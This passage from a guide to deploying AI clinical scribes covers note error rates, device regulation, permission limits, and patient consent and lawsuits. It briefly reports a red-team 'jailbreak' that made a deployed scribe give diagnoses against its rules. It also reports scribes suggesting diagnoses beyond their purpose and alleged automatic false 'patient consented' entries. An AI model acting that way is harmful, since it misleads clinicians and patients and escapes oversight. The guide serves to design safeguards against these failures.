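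Omissions accounted for 83% of the errors in one product and 54% in the other. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's. Biro and colleagues used the same scripts and review process for both, so the difference probably partly reflects the products. The same argument doesn't apply to the gap between their figures and the census, because the reviews differed. A resident who has just read a consultation aloud is well placed to notice what the note lacks, whereas the census panel rejected nearly all the omissions it was given. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error in the census.

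The census's results are much closer to those of other work when measured per note. At least one omission remained in 15.4% of its notes, and physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported accidental omissions in 18% of notes.

Biro and colleagues point out that omissions are harder to find if clinicians review their notes after seeing several more patients. One of their examples is a note that records an ear examination but not which ear was examined. A clinician could probably add that easily five minutes after the visit, but perhaps not at the end of the day.

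In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues report error rates that look much lower because they are calculated per sentence. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing notes from 25 mock consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and each transcript against its note, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out.

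Dividing by the 450 notes gives a more useful picture:

| Error | Total | Per note | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentence | 191 | 0.42 | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omitted sentence | 1,712 | 3.80 | 286 | 0.64 |

"Major" means the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Unsupported sentences were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% compared with 16.7%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one. Checking only for invented content would miss most of the errors that these doctors considered major.

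About 30% of the unsupported sentences were negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact. Asgari and colleagues considered these the most worrying, because a later reader who finds both versions may be unable to tell which is true. Major unsupported sentences appeared most often in the Plan section, where they can become instructions to a patient or a colleague.

These rates come from tests of an old model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe. The averages also mix good and bad configurations and include one experiment in which clinicians, not an LLM, wrote the notes, so the individual experiments are more informative. Across 25 notes, a revised prompt reduced major unsupported sentences from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. The new prompt included an "unknown" status for missing information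 and instructions to record important negatives.

A different change made the notes much worse. Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major unsupported sentences rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47. A newer model might well handle the extra step better, but the experiment shows why a clinic shouldn't assume that a plausible guardrail works, or that a vendor's old error rate still applies after the vendor changes the prompt.

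### The Veterans Health Administration comparison

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US government's health service for veterans, tested whether clinicians write better notes than AI tools, which audits of drafts can't show. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one.

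The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases, though the gap varied widely. For a visit about acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner, a journal for clinicians in US government health services. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, and scored even lower when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

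These scores measure overall quality, so they can't be converted into an error rate. An accurate but rambling note would lose marks for organisation and brevity. Raters can also disagree badly on such scales. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes, on the original version of the scale, had almost no correlation (0.07). But random disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between people and software rather than create one in all five cases. The VHA study also had six raters for each note, according to NEJM Clinician.

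The study's conditions may have favoured the clinicians. They wrote from a recording, with no patients waiting, and could probably give the note more attention than usual. Nobody corrected the tools' drafts, although all of the tools are meant to be used with a clinician who does. The study gives good reason not to file an unedited draft, but it doesn't show that a clinician produces worse notes with a scribe than without one.

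### Errors in notes that people write

Clinicians' own notes from ordinary practice are much less reliable than readers might infer from the VHA scores. In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues compared physicians' notes with secret recordings of visits by actors posing as patients. Across 105 visits, the physicians failed to document 455 findings and recorded 181 false ones, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false findings per visit.

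Similar errors appear in notes from real patients' visits. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) recorded 49 visits with 11 clinicians in veterans' clinics that did not use scribes. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. The researchers suspect templates, which can insert a block of standard findings whether or not the clinician checked them. If so, record software was adding normal findings from examinations that never happened years before LLMs began drafting notes.

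Only 45% of the same notes included a social or psychological problem when the patient brought it up, compared with 92% when the clinician did. A recording captures what the clinician didn't think important, but a note drafted from it may still leave that out. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes also under-represent concerns that patients mention in passing, as well as anything the clinician notices but doesn't say aloud.

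Emergency medicine may be worse. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* describes research in which observers followed nine emergency physicians at two institutions. The observers were not physicians and may have missed some of what happened, so the figure of half could be too high. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* reports a median observation time of under seven minutes across 180 encounters with nine physicians. That leaves little time for the long lists of questions and examinations that emergency notes often contain.

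Few studies apply the same test to human and AI notes, and those that do disagree. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from some of their transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported content than the LLM's, but fewer omissions. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated their own company's scribe and reported unsupported content in 31% of its notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. Fox and colleagues, whose own census includes no human-written notes, object that this result rests on a single yes-or-no question and that a test that flags a fifth of physicians' notes may be strict.

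The most important comparison for patients is between a draft the clinician has corrected and the note that clinician would have written without it. Taylor Anderson, who led a 2025 audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that nobody had yet studied the edited note that goes into the chart.

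## Set what the agent may do: no diagnosis, orders or signature of its own

How much harm an error does depends partly on what the agent can do with it. If a draft lists indapamide instead of ramipril, the clinician can still correct it. If the agent can send prescriptions, a pharmacy may hand out the wrong drug before anyone reads the note. A clinic should therefore write down the agent's job before it judges how well the agent does it. For the invented telephone call, this would be enough:

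> Draft a note of this consultation. Record what the patient and the clinician said, including any diagnosis, test or treatment that the clinician stated. Do not add others. Save the note as an unsigned draft. Only a clinician may file, order, send or sign.

Some of these rules limit what the note may contain, and others limit what the agent may do. Software can enforce the limits on actions almost completely, but enforcing the limits on content is much harder.

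### The British boundary

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has drawn a line that clinics can borrow. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains which documentation agents are medical devices and so have to comply with device law. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Being used in a hospital doesn't make it one. Of the nine products the guidance describes, five are not devices:

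- a scribe that produces a transcript
- a scribe that produces a summary, which the clinician corrects before saving it
- software that turns the conversation into structured entries, for instance for a medication list, which the clinician confirms
- software that suggests clinical codes for terms people used in the conversation
- software that drafts a letter or discharge summary, possibly with information from the patient's record.

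In each case a clinician reviews the output, and the manufacturer doesn't intend the product to add clinical recommendations. The other four are devices:

- a scribe with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment
- software that drafts a report from dictation and test results and also suggests diagnoses
- an agent that files transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them
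- an ordinary summarising scribe whose manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

In the invented call, an agent that prepares "stop amlodipine, start ramipril" as two entries for the clinician to confirm fits the third product on the first list. If the agent suggested that amlodipine caused the swelling, it would belong on the second list, even though many doctors would agree with the suggestion.

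The status of a product that files notes without review but does nothing else is less clear, because the agent in the example also orders tests. A clinic should still block unreviewed filing, given the error rates in unedited drafts.

### Why a disclaimer does not cancel a claim

Under UK law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, as set out in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. A scribe whose manufacturer's website promises better diagnosis is therefore a medical device, even if another scribe with identical functions is not.

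By the same reasoning, a manufacturer can't avoid regulation by adding a disclaimer. The manufacturer of the product with "generated insights" states that the product offers no recommendations beyond what people discussed, and warns users on screen that the insights don't replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The MHRA still treats the product as a device, because the sales material promotes the feature and the software produces diagnoses.

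The case is different when a summarising scribe occasionally produces a diagnosis nobody asked for, because the MHRA says unintended outputs and misuse by users "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". The manufacturer must still design the product to behave consistently with its stated purpose, and should consider what a reasonable user would expect from it. The regulator wants manufacturers to reduce risk first through design, then other protective measures, and only then warnings. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' ranking has a similar order, with reminders to be careful last.

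Buyers should therefore read the supplier's website and sales slides as well as the contract, and read them again after updates, because a new button can change a product's status. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, asks hospital boards to have a process for reviewing such changes and to have contracts that let them manage updates to the supplier's AI model. The letter also predicts that scribes will move on to ordering medicines and tests, so boards are likely to need that process.

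### A table of actions

The table below applies the British boundary to each action an agent might take. "After confirmation" means that the clinician sees and accepts the specific item, and the action then runs under the clinician's own account.

| Action | Setting | In the invented call |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | Allowed | All nine lines |
| Draft the note | Allowed | An unsigned draft with an empty Assessment |
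| Record a diagnosis the clinician stated | Allowed | None to record |
| Suggest a code for a stated term | Allowed after confirmation | Ankle swelling |
| Make or suggest a diagnosis | Blocked | "Swelling due to amlodipine" |
| Prepare an order the clinician stated | Allowed after confirmation | Ramipril 2.5 mg once a day |
| Choose an order, or place one | Blocked | A heart scan that nobody mentioned |
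| Send a letter or message | Allowed after confirmation | A copy of the plan for the patient |
| Sign the note | Blocked | The clinician signs |

Orders need the most care. "A kidney blood test" may match several items in a laboratory's catalogue, and choosing between them is a small clinical decision, so the agent should show the options and let the clinician choose. Each order also needs its own confirmation. With a single "accept all" button, a clinician in a hurry could approve an incorrect entry for indapamide along with two correct entries. Confirming orders one at a time takes longer, but it need not use up the time saved on the note, because the clinician would have had to enter those orders anyway.

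A clinic could reasonably be stricter and block prepared orders altogether until it knows how often the agent gets them wrong. The clinic would lose some convenience, but clinicians would prescribe as they do now.

### Put the limit in the agent's account

An instruction such as "never place an order" is a weak way to enforce the table because the model may not follow the instruction. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that outside testers got a scribe deployed in New Zealand's emergency departments to give diagnoses against its rules. The supplier replied that it had already found and fixed the weakness and that no user had been harmed. Health New Zealand said the problem stayed within the test session, which had no connection to its systems. If so, that separation limited the damage after the instructions failed.

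Account permissions can provide the same protection for an agent connected to the patient record. The agent needs its own account. If it uses the clinician's login, the record system can't distinguish its actions from the clinician's, and the agent gains the clinician's right to prescribe and sign. Its own account should let it read the approved sources for the current patient and create or edit unsigned drafts, but not sign, place orders, send messages or change the medication list.

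Prepared orders and letters go into a holding area, where they have no effect until the clinician releases them. The record system should enforce these limits rather than the scribe, so that a faulty update to the scribe can't remove them. The record system should also log every request it refuses. A properly working agent should not try to sign a note, so even one attempt is worth investigating.

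A clinic can check these limits in a few minutes by using the agent's account to try to sign a note, order a test, send a letter and add a medicine for a fictional patient. All four attempts should fail. The clinic should repeat the check after each update, and any permission that comes with a new feature should stay off until the clinic decides to turn it on.

Some record systems may not offer permissions this precise. The safest alternative is to give the agent no access to the record and have the clinician copy the finished draft into it by hand, as Berta's users do. This adds time to every note and conflicts with NHS England's policy, under which organisations are told to buy products that can connect to the patient record. Copying by hand is still better than giving the agent a clinician's full rights.

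Permissions cannot stop the agent from making a diagnosis, because an account that can write "puffy ankles" in a draft can also write "heart failure". The note's format and checks on its content have to enforce this limit. The template must allow an empty Assessment, and the software can reject any diagnosis that the agent doesn't link to words the clinician spoke. In the invented call, this check would stop "swelling due to amlodipine" because the clinician said nothing the agent could link it to. The check could miss a subtler error, such as turning the clinician's question "Could this be heart failure?" into a diagnosis of heart failure.

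### Recording a diagnosis and making one

Whether the agent may include a diagnosis should depend on who made it. A ban on all diagnoses would be easier to enforce, but it would produce more notes like the one in Fox and colleagues' census that left out the clinician's diagnosis of gastroenteritis.

Suppose the clinician in the invented call had said, "I think it's the amlodipine doing this." The note should then give amlodipine as the suspected cause and keep the clinician's doubt. If the patient had said, "It's my heart again," that would go under Subjective as the patient's own explanation. If the agent infers that amlodipine is to blame when nobody has said so, the draft must not present that inference as the clinician's assessment.

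The agent can flag the gap, because the MHRA allows a product that isn't a medical device to remind the clinician about data that may be missing. "No assessment recorded" is such a reminder, but "Consider a side effect of amlodipine" suggests a diagnosis, even when worded as a question ("Side effect of amlodipine?").

### Codes and billing diagnoses

A clinical code records a diagnosis or finding in a form that computers can sort and count. It usually omits the speaker's hedges, so a wrong code can look more certain than the sentence it came from. The MHRA's example of a coding tool that is not a medical device matches codes to terms people said explicitly and doesn't deduce diagnoses from what they implied.

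In the invented call, "puffy ankles" supports a code for ankle swelling. A code for high blood pressure would be a deduction, because neither speaker names the condition. The clinician can add the code in seconds if it is correct.

The software also has to check who was speaking, whom they were speaking about, and whether they were affirming the condition or ruling it out. If it only matched words, the husband's "I take warfarin" would match a code for long-term use of blood thinners.

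Billing adds pressure to fill an empty Assessment, because a claim for an outpatient visit in the United States needs a diagnosis code. Under the national outpatient coding rules, however, the coder uses the symptom when the clinician hasn't confirmed a diagnosis. The invented visit could be billed under ankle swelling, so the agent wouldn't need to come up with a disease.

The agent should follow the same rule for billing codes as for clinical ones, and should not rank its suggestions by how much they pay. It also should not copy billing codes into the patient's problem list, where later clinicians may assume that a code chosen to get a claim paid represents an established disease. Account permissions can prevent the copying.

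### The dispute over summaries

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, argues that summarising is more than an administrative task. It calls AI scribes "inference machines" because they select which information is important enough to include. When a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the college argues, the software is providing decision support "in all but name". For example, if a note of the invented call left out the inaudible allergy answer, the next prescriber might not realise that the question was still open, even though the note recommended nothing.

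The college also objects to relying on the manufacturer's stated purpose, because similar products could face different rules depending on how they are marketed. It expects that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. Previously, suppliers had to register their product as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS's list of self-certified suppliers.

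When the MHRA (2026) announced the guidance, before these objections appeared, it said that the guidance doesn't change the law. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that the aim was to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk tools, while products that support diagnosis or treatment would stay regulated. Under the guidance, software isn't a device just because it influences care. For example, a software-generated summary of a meeting of clinical experts may be valuable for a clinical decision, but the MHRA doesn't consider documenting the meeting a medical purpose.

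Industry largely agrees. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a position statement from the technology trade association techUK, describes the earlier device requirement as a cautious interim measure. It argues that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as an algorithm that diagnoses disease from scans, and notes that NHS buyers can still insist on device status.

The college is right about how summaries affect care, because choosing what to leave out is a judgement. Several of the audits found that omissions were the most common error. techUK goes too far when it refers to innovations that "do not pose clinical risk". One of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' census invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, and the MHRA lists hallucination as a known hazard of these products.

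It is less clear how much protection the old requirement gave. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an independent body. Under British rules, software reaches that class if, for example, it estimates the probability of a disease and clinicians are meant to rely on the result when choosing treatment. Manufacturers of most Class I devices assess their own products. They still have legal duties, including reporting serious incidents to the regulator, and losing those duties for scribes is a real drawback. But a clinic could not have learned from Class I registration how often a product omits an allergy. It needs evidence from testing for that, whatever the product's legal status.

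The college's digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, says scribes would bring the most benefit as part of an agentic system connected to the patient record, which could help clinicians order the right tests. Such a system would fit the table of actions as long as a clinician confirms each order, but software that recommends tests would need to meet device requirements.

In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and a clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training is worth having, but it leaves the customer to catch errors, and the customer may have less than a minute per note. Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* also recommends training, along with a clear framework for using the tools safely. The organisation,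 which advises doctors on legal risk, tells them that they are responsible for the accuracy of the notes.

The British position may change again. A national commission on AI in healthcare made 44 recommendations in its September 2026 report. They include continuous monitoring of products after approval, penalties for developers and a right for patients to know when AI is involved in their care, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has also opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

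### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) draws almost the same line, and its page on digital scribes rejects disclaimers for the same reason. Both regulators allow a scribe that isn't a device to use the patient's record when it drafts a discharge summary, but the TGA's example adds that the product must not determine which parts of the record are relevant. It is hard to see how software could condense a long history without doing that. A supplier could avoid the problem by having the clinician choose which entries to include.

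The TGA is more flexible about suggestions. A scribe that recommends a diagnosis is a medical device, but it may be exempt from entry in the national register if it only supports a health professional's judgement, shows how it reached the recommendation and doesn't analyse information from another medical device. Even then, the supplier must notify the TGA and meet the safety and performance principles.

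In an earlier report by the regulator, the TGA, quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*, users said that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond their stated purpose. The TGA has since asked suppliers for details of their products, and its *Digital Scribes* warns that some may have to remove features or stop supplying the product. *Healthcare software*, by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, notes that medical software is an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027.

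Device status in the European Union also depends on intended purpose, but the classes differ. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally Class IIa or higher, so a scribe that suggests diagnoses would usually need independent certification. The EU regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, which the MHRA's guidance for Great Britain doesn't cover.

### The United States

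US rules leave more room for an agent that suggests diagnoses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices there, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. The guidance doesn't mention scribes, but it would cover many of the features that suppliers might add to them. The software has to meet four criteria, set by a federal law:

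1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

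A list of possible diagnoses for the clinician to consider can meet all four criteria. A single answer normally fails the third, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for the clinician to review and finalise. It may offer just one diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. A feature like this would make a scribe a medical device in Britain, but in the United States it could reach clinics without FDA review.

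Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, including by failing to act without a prompt. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or of recited sentences is also a device. A scribe that looked for signs of disease in the sound of the patient's voice would probably be one too.

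Federal rules for certifying health record software are also becoming looser. ONC, the office that oversees this certification, published the final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) on 28 October. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule takes effect on 28 December and removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. It also ends the requirements for developers of certified systems to disclose how their decision-support tools work and to manage the risks of predictive ones.

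HealthDay (2026) reported in May, when the rule was still a proposal, that the government believed few people had used these disclosures. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep them, saying they were critical to trust and patient safety. Raj Ratwani, a patient safety researcher quoted in the same article, said that even under the old rules, no federal safeguard vetted scribe software. A US clinic that wants to know how a supplier built and tested its agent should make that disclosure a term of the contract.

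In the United States, therefore, clinics can often choose whether to block suggested diagnoses. The drawback of a block is that a good model may suggest a diagnosis that a tired clinician has missed. A clinic that wants such suggestions can get them from a separate tool, tested for that purpose, that shows its reasoning on a separate screen and can't write to the draft. If the clinician agrees with a suggestion, they can state the diagnosis themselves, and the documentation agent can record it.

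## Authorise the inputs: consent, identity and sources

An agent that can't sign or order anything can still record someone who never agreed to it, put a draft in the wrong patient's record, or replace the inaudible allergy answer with an entry from ten years ago. Software can prevent much of this by holding the agent back until four checks have passed:

| Check | What must be true | If it isn't |
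|---|---|---|
| Permission | Everyone on the call knows about the recording and agrees to it | The clinician writes the note without the agent |
| Identity | An authorised clinician has opened the right patient's encounter | The record button stays locked |
| Sources | The clinic has approved each part of the record that the agent will read | The agent works from the transcript alone |
| Retention | The recording has a deletion date, which the clinic can postpone | The record button stays locked |

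### Who has to agree to a recording

In the United States, recording law varies by state. One-party states require consent from only one person in the conversation, who can be the clinician, while all-party states require it from everyone. More than a dozen states are all-party, according to *All about AI scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, has no specific rule about telling patients that a scribe is in use, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

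California is an all-party consent state, and CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells practices there to get explicit consent from everyone in the room before recording, at every encounter. Spoken consent is enough, but the clinician should document it. Florida has no consent law specific to AI in health care, but the law firm Phelps Dunbar (2026) says the state's general recording law also requires consent from everyone the software records. In either state, the clinician in the invented call would need the husband's consent as well as the patient's.

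Some states have added duties for AI scribes. Since 1 August 2026, Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026) has required health professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of an appointment for AI to transcribe. The original version, Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), would have required the patient's consent and an opt-out. Under the Act, a professional who doesn't tell patients risks discipline by the licensing board, but patients can sue only over gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Louisiana otherwise still allows recording with the consent of just one participant, according to Recording Law's *Louisiana HB 475*. Rhode Island's new law also requires notice, and the provider must review the note for accuracy at the end of the visit, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

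NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians can rely on implied consent, instead of asking for explicit consent, when they use a scribe for a patient's own care. They must still tell the patient about the scribe at the start of the session, and they can't use it if the patient says no. NHS England expects that patients who are familiar with the technology may eventually not need to be told every time. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) covered the guidance on 2 April.

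In California, a patient's silence isn't consent, but in England the clinician can go ahead if the patient has heard the explanation and doesn't object. Someone who is unwell or worried about annoying the doctor may well stay quiet, so it is better to ask "Is that all right?" even where the law doesn't require it. Asking everyone also helps with telephone calls, because the patient may be in a state with stricter rules than the clinician's.

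### The lawsuits over consent

A patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, on 26 November 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco) reports the complaint's allegation that Sharp began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025 without telling patients or letting them refuse. The plaintiff says he found out by reading the note from his July appointment. The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened.

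Sharp declined to comment on the litigation. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

According to an estimate in the lawsuit, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that the lawsuit cites damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, that comes to $500 million, though a court could award far less or nothing.

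Three patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court on 8 April 2026. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their law firm, Potter Handy, alleges that the patients received no clear notice that Abridge would record them or that the audio would leave the clinic. The complaint names the health organisations, not Abridge, as defendants, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its supplier will be held responsible for missing consent. Neither this case nor the one against Sharp appears to have produced a ruling on whether the allegations are true.

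Two later lawsuits also concern what happens to the recording afterwards. In one, patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania allegedly knew from their clinicians that an AI tool would be used. But the complaint, described in National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, alleges that nobody told them Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes. *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use* (Ferrarin, 2026) reported the case on 4 November.

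On 20 November, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports her allegation that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from the visits to improve its commercial models. Ohio generally allows recording with one party's consent, but her claims include breach of confidence and of an implied contract, which don't depend on how many people consented. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Its response to the court is due by 14 December, according to WHIO-TV's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026).

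These allegations suggest that "I'm using an AI tool" is too little to tell a patient. The sample wording that Abridge gives clinicians, which Sisson quotes, explains that the tool records the conversation and asks for permission, but doesn't mention where the recording goes. NHS England's version adds that the clinic will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. For the invented call, the clinician could say:

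> I'd like to use software that records this call and drafts my notes. The recording goes to the company that runs the software, and they delete it after 30 days. They can't use it for anything else. I can write the notes myself if you'd prefer. Is it all right with you, and with anyone else who can hear us, if I use the software?

To keep these promises, the clinic should have a contract with the supplier that sets the same deletion date and forbids the same uses.

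### Log consent as an event

If the allegation about Sharp's charts is true, patients' records contain false statements about what the patients decided. It doesn't matter much whether an LLM or a fixed template produced them, because either can add "patient consented to recording" even if nobody asked. An LLM can write the sentence because many notes contain similar ones, and a template can add it to every note.

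The software should therefore log consent as an event, and the LLM should never write the consent statement. Before recording, the clinician asks each person for consent and enters each answer. The software stores the answers with the time, the clinician's name and the version of the explanation the clinic was using, and only then unlocks the record button. Ordinary code can turn this entry into a sentence for the note, such as "Patient and husband agreed to recording at 10:02." Without an entry, the software doesn't record or add the sentence. This is a forcing function, the strongest kind of safeguard in the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' ranking.

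The clinician can ask for consent before recording, then confirm it aloud once the recording has started: "You've both said you're happy for me to record this." The recording can't capture the original agreement, but the confirmation gives the clinic some evidence beyond the clinician's log entry, which a busy clinician may mark "agreed" out of habit. The clinic can compare a sample of log entries with the opening seconds of the recordings.

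Asking for consent with Abridge's 37-word sample wording takes about 15 seconds, or five minutes over 20 patients. That is nearly a third of the average time saving in the JAMA study, whose logs don't record time spent talking.

A written consent form can explain who receives the audio and how long they keep it. That makes the spoken question at each visit shorter, but the form shouldn't replace it. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent should be separate from the pile of paperwork patients face, and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

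### When someone refuses or changes their mind

A patient may be comfortable being recorded while discussing swollen ankles but not drug use. TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* reports on a study whose researchers recommend letting patients consent for some types of visit and not others. The software can store that preference, but the clinician should still ask each time, because a routine visit can turn to a sensitive subject.

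If anyone refuses, the clinician writes the note in the usual way. NHS England tells clinicians to explain how refusing might affect the appointment, for instance by leaving less time to talk. This is honest but can easily sound like pressure, so the clinician should also say that the patient will get the same treatment. Clinics need to leave enough time for clinicians to write these notes themselves, because clinicians who run late when people refuse have a reason to discourage refusals.

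When patients can't decide for themselves, NHS England advises clinicians to check whether someone else has legal authority to decide and whether the patient has objected before. If neither applies, the clinician must act in the patient's best interests.

If someone withdraws consent midway, the clinician should stop recording at once. In England, the withdrawal applies only to future use of the agent, but the patient can separately object to the clinic storing or using what it has already recorded. A simple policy for any clinic is to ask whether it may use the existing recording, and to draft a note from it only if everyone agrees.

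Drafting from part of a conversation is also a safety risk, because the note can look complete when it isn't. If the recording of the invented call stopped after line 6, the draft would contain the swelling and the blood pressure but none of the treatment. When a recording is partial, the safer default is for the clinician to write the whole note. Any draft made from a partial recording should show where the gap is, even if the clinician only paused the recording for a few minutes.

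Deleting the first part immediately can also be wrong. In the UK, patients who object can ask the organisation to restrict the use of their data while it considers the objection, and it mustn't delete the data during that time. The software therefore needs a way to lock a recording so that nobody can use or erase it.

### The right patient, encounter and clinician

Nobody in the invented call says the patient's name. If the clinician had the previous patient's record open, nothing in the transcript would reveal the mistake, and the draft could list ramipril as a new medicine for someone who was never on the call.

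The agent should take the patient's identity from the record system, not from the conversation. The clinician confirms the patient's name and date of birth as usual and opens the encounter, and the software ties the recording to that encounter. If the clinician opens another patient's record halfway through to answer a colleague's question, the draft must still go to the first patient's record. Closing the encounter should stop the recording, or the next patient's conversation could end up in the same note.

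The content of the call can sometimes reveal a mix-up. If the clinician says to stop amlodipine but the open record doesn't list it, either the medication list is out of date or the record belongs to someone else. The software can prompt the clinician to confirm the patient before it saves the draft. This check is only a backup, since many patients take the same common medicines.

The software also needs to identify the clinician responsible for the draft. Each clinician should log in individually, even on a shared tablet, and the software should check that they are allowed to use the agent and see this patient's record. If a colleague takes over partway through, the software should record when, because the person who signs may not have heard the earlier conversation and needs to know which statements they can't confirm from memory.

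### What relatives and staff say

The husband's warfarin doesn't belong in the patient's medication list, but the agent can't simply ignore relatives. If the husband had said, "They've been taking ibuprofen for their knees," the clinician would want it in the note, because ibuprofen can cause swelling and raise blood pressure. The agent has to work out who is speaking and whom the statement is about:

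| Statement | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The husband describes the patient's medicines | Include it and name the husband as the source |
| The husband describes his own medicines | Leave it out unless the clinician adds it |
| A nurse reads out the patient's blood pressure | Include it and name the nurse as the source |
| A receptionist mentions another patient | Leave it out |
| The speaker or the subject is unclear | Ask the clinician |

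NHS England leaves clinicians to decide which information about other people to keep, and they should remove anything the record doesn't need. A relative's health sometimes matters, though. If the patient had taken the husband's warfarin by mistake, it would be highly relevant, and the note should explicitly identify the tablets as his.

The husband also first speaks on line 7, when the recording is already running. If he wasn't part of the consent conversation, the clinician should pause the recording, explain it to him and ask for his consent. Software could prompt the clinician when it detects a new voice, although it will sometimes mistake one speaker for another.

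Telling voices apart can create a separate privacy problem. Guidehouse, a consultancy, warns that an Illinois law lets people sue over biometric identifiers, which can include voiceprints, and that the risk covers staff as well as patients. The risk depends mainly on whether the product only captures audio or also creates or uses an identifier based on someone's voice. Labelling the speakers in one call doesn't require a lasting profile of the husband's voice, so a clinic can reasonably tell the supplier not to keep one.

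### How much of the record the agent should read

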